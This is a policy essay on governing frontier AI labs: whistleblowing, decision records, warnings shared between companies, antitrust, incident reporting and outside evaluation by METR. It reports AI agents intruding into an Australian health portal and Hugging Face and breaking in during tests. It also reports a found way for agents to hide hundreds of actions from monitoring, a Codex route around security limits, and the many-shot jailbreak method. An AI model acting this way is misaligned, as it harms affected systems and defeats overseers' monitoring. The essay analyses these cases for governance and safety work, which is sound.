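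The bill also responds to the problem Kokotajlo faced. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office complains that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from talking to the federal government, including Congress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

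Passing the bill would help by making it safer to speak. A fired employee would still have to prove why the company fired them, which is hard when managers offer another reason. A law against retaliation also does not make anyone act on the warning. OpenAI could have treated its two employees well and still ignored their emails.

### Proposals to build a profession

Thomas wants to give safety staff more influence inside their companies. Under his proposal for a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), each developer would designate "safety officers", who would form a standing committee across firms. It would be modelled on a technical committee of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the SRO for the electricity grid. Like that committee, the officers could raise emerging risks with the SRO's board without going through their own managers.

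Thomas also suggests that officers who sign off on required safety evaluations could need a licence from the SRO. The licence would make them personally accountable for what they sign, and they could take it to another employer. He compares this arrangement to the outside community and recognition that actuaries and attorneys get from their professional bodies.

This would supply much of what AI staff now lack if a company could not release a model without the officer's signature. An officer who refused would then be in the surgeon's position, since any replacement would also risk a licence. But Thomas doesn't say whether one officer's refusal would hold up a release. The company would also still choose and pay its officers, so it could pick agreeable ones. And a portable credential is less useful when only a handful of companies build frontier models, and all of them may be wary of hiring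 someone who held up a rival's release.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call for stable careers for people who test models from outside the companies. They also propose scholarships that require years of service in return, which American intelligence agencies have used to compete with private salaries. They want conflict-of-interest rules as well, so that evaluation is a profession "rather than a waystation to frontier company employment". An evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to go easy on it now, even if nobody there ever mentions a job.

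In their article, they also write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment": models outgrow the tests, and results carry uncertainty that nobody reports. This makes the work harder to license. A medical board can discipline a careless doctor because doctors largely agree on what careful treatment looks like. A board for AI safety officers could punish someone for hiding a result or signing without looking, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether an honest officer should have known that a test was too weak. Licensing could therefore begin with honesty and procedure, and add standards of competence as the field agrees on them.

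### A name on each decision

A profession takes years to build. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something that a company could start on by itself, which is to write down who is responsible for each important decision before acting on it. The record would cover:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
- who made the decision
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it
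- what happened afterwards.

The owner of the decision has to be a named person, senior enough to answer for it. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary that leaves out the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without retaliation. The summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection they want for objectors to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished.

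The record has to cover both the release of a model and earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. OpenAI's staff made such a choice on 27 June, when they let the suspicious cybersecurity test continue.

The proposal would have turned the two employees' emails from messages that executives could brush aside into a formal challenge that a named person had to answer. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the company's day-to-day security decisions. But the Times didn't identify who replied to the emails, so outsiders can't tell who decided to carry on. An executive who had to sign the words "we are continuing because of the release date" might have thought about it for longer, but the record alone wouldn't have forced a different answer.

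For that reason the proposal also includes a power to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to say who holds it and to show that someone has used it, or tested it with independent observers present. If neither has happened, the company should say so. The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September shows why they insist on this. They don't want the number of stops to become a score, since frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or poor work earlier on. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure.

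A company could publish its records and say who holds which powers without waiting for its rivals or revealing what its models can do. Giving an outsider the power to stop work would take a contract, and making that power last would take a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing an expensive stop can withdraw. They also accept that too much personal exposure would push people towards whichever choice is easiest to defend. They therefore propose judging the owner on whether they disclosed the evidence and replied to the warning in writing, rather than on the outcome. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

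Research on companies that already keep such paperwork gives some reason for caution. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on issues such as fairness, transparency and safety. In the older studies, this work usually depended on individual enthusiasts. Since 2023, more companies have created specialist roles and routine procedures, and some employers now include good documentation in staff performance targets.

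Staff in these roles still often lack the authority, training and organisational backing to do the work well. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, companies tended to make fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning people who knew how to do it. It was often unclear who was responsible for documentation, models changed faster than staff could update the documents, and some practitioners worried that the work was becoming a compliance exercise. A decision register could easily become one too, with staff filling in every name but writing up the challenge only after the decision.

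Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review shows more about what staff experience than about whether a document ever changed a decision. Much of the evidence concerns fairness and explainability in ordinary products, where the stakes and the staff differ from those at a frontier laboratory. It still seems relevant that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of these issues than those elsewhere, and often attributed this to EU rules, especially on privacy. Staff may find it easier to raise a concern when they can point to a law as well as their own conscience.

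## How companies warn each other

Even when managers act on a warning from their own staff, some of the people who most need it may work for a rival. Frontier developers build their models in similar ways, so many models are open to the same jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that a jailbreak discovered at one laboratory may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single company's reviewers can respond.

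In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

AI companies have several reasons to keep quiet about faults in their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that the value of sharing falls quickly if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. These fears are reasonable. The first company to admit a fault gets the bad press, even if its rivals' models have the same fault. Its warning could help a plaintiff prove that it knew about a danger. Explaining a weakness may also reveal trade secrets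 about how the company trains its models. And a company can benefit from its rivals' warnings without sending any of its own.

The US Justice Department has slightly reduced the legal risk. In guidance issued on 3 December 2026, it said that detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can strongly support a finding that a company's compliance programme works (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). This rewards companies for reporting their own problems to the government, but gives them no new reason to warn rivals.

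### The Frontier Model Forum

The main formal channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum. In June, its director listed six members for Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list does not include xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the Accord, or any developer based in China or continental Europe.

Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing their risks, and to promise at least three years of financial support. These conditions are a sensible way to build trust among members, but a developer too careless to qualify may need the warnings most.

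In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and who might be behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

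Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. If one company learns that a rival's model has become much better at hacking, it can use that information to design a safety test but not to improve its own product.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, where the same answer could help a researcher or an attacker. This is evidence of cooperation, but the Forum's accounts of the first year don't include how many warnings members sent or how many led to a fix. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that withholds information.

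Companies are probably most willing to share warnings that also protect their business. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from replicating their models.

### The route of one warning

Anthropic briefed other developers on a technique called "many-shot jailbreaking" before publishing it in April 2024. This is one of the few warnings between companies that outsiders can trace. Anthropic's researchers had found that if a long prompt contained enough invented conversations in which an AI assistant answered harmful questions, a model would often continue the pattern and answer a real harmful question at the end. The technique also worked on other companies' models.

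The Forum has since said it helped pass on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. It arranged for researchers in similar jobs at other member companies to hear about them, and did the same with OpenAI's reports on malicious users. It didn't name the jailbreaks, though many-shot jailbreaking was probably among them, and it didn't report what the recipients did next.

Mehta proposes a longer reporting chain that would end with someone responsible for acting on the warning. A "finder", such as a company's test team, would send a structured report to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank it by severity and pass it to a group of "defenders", who would already have a plan for that type of danger. The defenders would be independent of the reporting company and would include government evaluators and outside experts. The Forum can deliver a warning, but the public documents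 don't describe anyone whose job is to make sure the recipient fixes the problem.

OpenAI's public admission in July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, seems to have been the most useful warning of 2026. The Forum's agreement covers model autonomy, so it probably allowed OpenAI to share the signs its staff had noticed in May, but the agreement is voluntary and didn't require OpenAI to do so. Hugging Face isn't a member, so it would not have received such a warning anyway.

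### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

After a plane crash in 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. In cybersecurity, companies warn each other through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), usually one for each industry. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* describes a recent example, founded by eight telecommunications companies and governed by their security chiefs.

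| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Cybersecurity ISACs |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Companies' security teams |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | The centre and its other members |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names and identifying details before publishing anything | The sender marks how widely recipients may pass on the information, and many centres accept anonymous reports |
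| Immunity | The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish its author, and waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported within ten days | A 2015 law shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing technical details of threats |
| What stays unprotected | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | The weak security that let the attacker in |

A pilot who reports an honest mistake can escape punishment for it. A bank that shares details of a hack is protected only for sharing them, and its customers can still sue over the hack. AI companies would therefore probably need protection like the pilots' before they reported many of their own near misses, though the banks' kind might be enough for warnings about outside attackers.

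Aviation's system also lets an employee report without asking a manager. With an equivalent for AI, the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring could have sent their concern somewhere else. Confidentiality would be harder to arrange, though. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an expert might easily guess which of a handful of AI companies had trained an unusual model.

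No AI centre yet combines these features. The White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025, but the closest thing the government is known to have launched is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that opened in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it with voluntary help from industry. They check reports of software flaws found by AI, remove duplicates and coordinate repairs. This helps the owners of the faulty software, but jailbreaks and agents that escape from tests are a different type of problem. By September the administration had substantially scaled back Gold Eagle, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

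The older legal protection, the 2015 law, was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, because that would be faster than building new institutions. It probably would be faster, but the Forum's channel reaches only its members.

### What antitrust law allows

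American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a warning usually carries less legal risk than agreeing on how to respond to it. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical details of threats and defences, which they distinguished from sharing prices, costs or business plans.

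Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to AI. Rivals can probably discuss particular vulnerabilities, malicious users, incidents and defensive techniques. They get closer to breaking the law when they discuss what their models can do, when they will release them, or how fast to develop new ones. A company may slow down on its own, but a court could treat an agreement among several companies to slow down as a deal to restrict output.

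The Forum's "capabilities of concern" are a delicate subject because a warning that a new model can break into banks also reveals to competitors how good the model is. The limits on how members may use such information and the Forum's legal safeguards should help, but companies have little general guidance. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

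In his September 2026 call for a slowdown, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the work to airlines helping each other with safety (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

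Amodei and Lehane disagreed less than it seems. The talks Lehane described appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Amodei also wanted rivals to be able to coordinate their pace, which is much harder to do under existing law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that current legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such a deal.

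By 7 October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal officials were wary of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. The Justice Department was more open to helping. On 17 September its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said it was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI threats. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

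The sceptics of an antitrust exemption seem to be right about ordinary warnings. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without one, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for keeping quiet about a vulnerability. New guidance would still reassure lawyers, though it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would go further by protecting companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill.

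To protect a broader agreement more quickly, Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under the act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers and shield it from antitrust liability. The developers could then form an early version of a self-regulatory organisation and write testing guidelines for the government to approve. But the act requires the attorney general to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The attorney general might struggle to make that finding for simple warnings, which the Justice Department's antitrust chief thinks existing law can accommodate.

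### What voluntary sharing leaves out

An exemption would let companies talk to each other, but would not require them to tell anyone else. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering its agent's intrusion into the Australian health portal to tell the government. The agent had affected a public service, and a group of AI developers would have had no duty to warn that service.

Australia's government called the disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it released and accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review led by the prime minister's department. Piper Alderman reports that the review recommended considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. It also recommended exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

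The Forum's May brief is more cautious about compulsory reporting. It argues that broad rules would make serious incidents harder to spot among minor ones and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. The Forum's members would have to follow such rules, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. Still, aviation practice supports part of the argument. American airlines must report accidents to the government immediately, while near misses can be reported to NASA voluntarily and in confidence. Australia could combine compulsory and voluntary reporting in much the same way.

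A first notice doesn't need a full explanation, which weakens the objection to short deadlines. OpenAI could have told Australian officials which portal the agent had entered and sent its analysis later. The officials could then have started their own checks up to a month earlier.

The government has not yet decided how quickly companies must report or what counts as an incident. The deadline's starting point will also matter. A deadline counted from discovery could have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI waited, but not the previous 54 days, when it didn't know about the intrusion. Such a deadline could also discourage companies from looking for intrusions, so a duty to report would probably need to come with a duty to monitor.

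## How outside evaluators check a company's account

Even a company that monitors its models closely decides for itself how to describe what it finds. Outside evaluators can check that description, but only as far as the company gives them access. This work includes three different jobs, which people often group together as "auditing".

Outside evaluators can test a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They can check the safeguards around it by attacking them, for instance by trying to get a harmful action past a monitoring system. They can also audit a company against its policy to find out whether managers ran the tests they promised and acted on the results.

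| Work | Access the evaluator needs | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model before release, ideally with its safeguards off and its written reasoning visible | The next version may behave differently |
| Checking safeguards | Monitoring systems, internal code and the engineers who run them | An attacker may find a route that the evaluator missed |
| Auditing against a policy | Test logs, records of decisions and private interviews with staff | The policy may be too weak |

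In all three cases, the company usually grants the access. Nguyen and colleagues write that it does so at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A company could therefore give evaluators generous access to a model it is proud of and much less access to the next one.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has done a lot of this work. METR's *Updates* lists tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also lists two three-week exercises in which METR staff attacked the internal monitoring at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, finding new vulnerabilities both times. But it lists no full audit of whether a company had kept to its own policy. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy to have an outside review of that kind about once a year, covering whether staff had followed the procedures but not whether the results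 were good.

### How much confidence an audit can give

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At a higher level, auditors see more and can be more confident in their conclusion. The levels include:

- Limited assurance, which takes a few weeks and covers one system. Auditors can send prompts to several versions of the model, run private tests for dangerous capabilities, and read a little non-public material about the system and the decisions around it.
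- Moderate assurance, which takes months and also covers the company's general practices. Auditors get a partial view of how the system works inside, read documents such as unredacted safety cases, interview staff in several departments, and monitor some things continuously.
- Very high assurance, which is continuous. Auditors understand the company's systems, computing hardware and governance well enough to detect active attempts to deceive them, and their findings would be "treaty-grade".

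The remaining level, high assurance, lies between moderate and very high.

An auditor who expects deception has to look for files that the company didn't hand over. This is also useful when the company is acting in good faith, because honest companies hand over incomplete files too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins during its tests missed one of the four because staff had relied on an AI agent to get through so many transcripts quickly. An auditor who had checked only the runs in that search would also have missed it.

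### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented example of an outsider checking a company's account is METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and METR considered whether the evidence supported this. Because METR was judging an argument, its review doesn't fit neatly into any of the three jobs.

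Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, which mostly describe separate layers of protection. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also thought it would very likely have noticed any severe misalignment that ran through all of a model's behaviour. It expected its safeguards to stop most of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt.

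Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which gave them a little more information than the public had. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and left its conclusions as they were.

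METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from the models it had in July was low. But METR believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

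A calculation shows why METR's reason matters. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail.

- Overall risk: 5% × 10% × 20% = 0.1%
- Risk once a model is certainly capable enough: 100% × 10% × 20% = 2%

The risk grows twentyfold even though neither the model's alignment nor the safeguards have got worse. METR's criticism also applies to the 10% and 20% figures, since it doubted that Anthropic had good evidence about either. So the review supports a conclusion about the models of July 2026 but gives very little reassurance about their successors. A company that quoted only METR's agreement would leave out this limitation, which is the most important part of the review.

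METR's criticism is based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of its public report and that are still secret. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't judge the examples for themselves, but they learned from METR's review of a single document that the unpublished evidence was unfavorable, which is useful and which they could not have learned from Anthropic's public report.

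METR may have relied on capability partly because it can measure capability without much help. In a March review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on its own estimates of how long a software task various Claude models could complete. It has no comparable way to measure a company's internal monitoring from outside. In that review too, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

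METR doesn't always accept the argument. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, had not adequately supported its conclusion about models that automate AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that took them into account. Outside review can therefore improve what a company tells the public, at least when the company is willing to act on criticism.

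### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator has lasting, employee-level access inside a company and can see more than the documents managers choose to send. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators this kind of permanent access. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

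Control over publication was the hardest detail to settle. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. On 14 October METR proposed that companies should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

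CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

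Most evaluators will get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier will do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is starting in the lowest tier, although it studies one of the most dangerous risks Anthropic tests for. It is reviewing the part of the August risk report about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

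OpenAI had already tried something similar. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and used computers that stayed on site. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

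In three weeks, outside evaluators found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for its Codex coding agents to bypass security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI has since said it fixed every vulnerability that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't say whether OpenAI had redacted anything from it.

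This pilot ended a month before Altman made his promise, so it shows what OpenAI would tolerate but doesn't count as keeping that promise. It is still strong evidence for giving outside evaluators access. Two evaluators found serious gaps that OpenAI's own engineers had left open, even though the company was expanding its monitoring in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's arrangement produced its first large results on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds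 of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

METR had met fewer obstacles earlier in the year, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk of AI agents acting against the companies' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access are likely to see more trade secrets, so they may become better informed while the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

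The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has worked inside several laboratories would be an obvious target for spies and a tempting hire for rivals. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

On the same day as the assessment, METR used its new access to disagree with Anthropic about one of the company's own rules, an early warning threshold for the danger of models automating AI research, which the August risk report had also covered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This is close to a real audit because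 METR was checking the company against a stated standard. But Anthropic wrote that standard, had changed the threshold since its previous risk report, and can carry on even if METR publicly disagrees.

### Who chooses the checker, and who pays

An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has much the same conflict of interest as one who hopes for a job at the company. Either can usually go easy on the company without lying, by choosing a narrower test or softening a sentence, and may not notice doing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this argument, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

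METR is fairly independent financially. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no single company should be able to cut off its funding. But according to its website, AI companies have also given it model access and tokens (free use of their models), and it would have much less to evaluate without them. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a closer tie. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude, so it earns money when Claude sells, though its evaluators may still be scrupulous.

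The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no standard for independence and doesn't say that the government will choose or approve the evaluators.

Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies such as Moody's estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the borrowers, and later the banks that packaged home loans into securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the agency whose opinion it liked best, so strict agencies lost business.

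The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year. Flawed statistical models and falling house prices were partly to blame, so the fees that issuers paid rating agencies can't explain all of it. Agencies had also charged ordinary corporate borrowers for decades without a comparable disaster. One difference was that a few banks supplied much of the mortgage business, so losing one meant losing significant revenue. Evaluators of frontier AI have even fewer potential customers.

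Accountants lost the right to police themselves over a similar conflict of interest. Until 2002, the big American accounting firms inspected each other's work under a scheme run by the profession. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Around the same time, a rival firm finished inspecting Andersen and gave it a clean report.

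Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies. The federal securities regulator appoints its five members, no more than two of whom can be accountants. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor.

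Companies still pay their auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains, but Congress created a board, the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors. There is some evidence that this helps. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that refused them. Auditors who were open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differ in other ways too, so this isn't as convincing as an experiment.

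### A randomised trial in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and included 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

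1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent a second team, without warning the auditor, to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is unlikely to happen through honest mistakes.

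Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported far more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, averaged over several pollutants, a modest drop compared with how much factories differ from one another. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. They had good reason to clean up, because the regulator now had reports it could believe and could close a factory that went far over the limit.

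The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, the pay or the second measurements. A company that adopts only one of these features shouldn't expect the whole benefit. AI evaluation currently has very few of these features.

| In the Gujarat trial | In frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Companies choose their evaluators |
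| A common pool paid a fixed fee | METR raises its own funding, but there is no common pool |
| A second team repeated some measurements | Nobody routinely repeats an evaluator's work |
| Accurate auditors earned more | Accuracy affects only an evaluator's reputation |
| The state set the pollution limits | Companies write most of their own thresholds and can change them |
| A regulator could act on the results | In most cases the company decides what to do |

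One advantage of AI evaluation is that METR can publish its conclusions. The Gujarat auditors reported to the regulator, so the public had little chance to notice that so many factories were just under the limit.

The comparison with Gujarat is also unfair to METR in one respect, because METR's reviews have been blunt and nothing suggests that it invents results. But auditing in Gujarat became corrupt in a market where every factory had to buy an audit and could shop around for a lenient auditor. The six companies that signed the Accord now all need an outside evaluator. If customers or the law begin to require a clean report, cheaper and more lenient firms than METR will have a reason to offer one.

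Some of the Gujarat features would be hard to copy. Random assignment needs several competent evaluators, who are scarce. It would also spread each company's secrets among more people, although companies could agree on a vetted list beforehand. Similar ideas have failed for lack of political support. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law sent the idea to the securities regulator for study, and the regulator never adopted it.

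A common pool looks more practical. Nguyen and colleagues would put companies' funding and access to their models, including those used only internally, in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. They would also keep industry money away from whoever defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. A company could still break the agreement, but everyone would notice.

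Repeating a sample of the work may be the easiest feature to adopt. A second team could rerun a model test or check that a company had handed over all of its test logs, although judging whether a model is dangerous leaves more room for honest disagreement than measuring a chimney's emissions. The team could also check repairs, and OpenAI could start by inviting someone to confirm that it has fixed the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found.

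## What holds companies to voluntary promises

An outside evaluator can show that a company has broken a promise, but usually can't make the company keep it. Yet the most capable AI systems are still governed mostly by voluntary promises. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six governance arrangements and considers the frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest design. Rost includes them because they are what currently governs the most capable systems.

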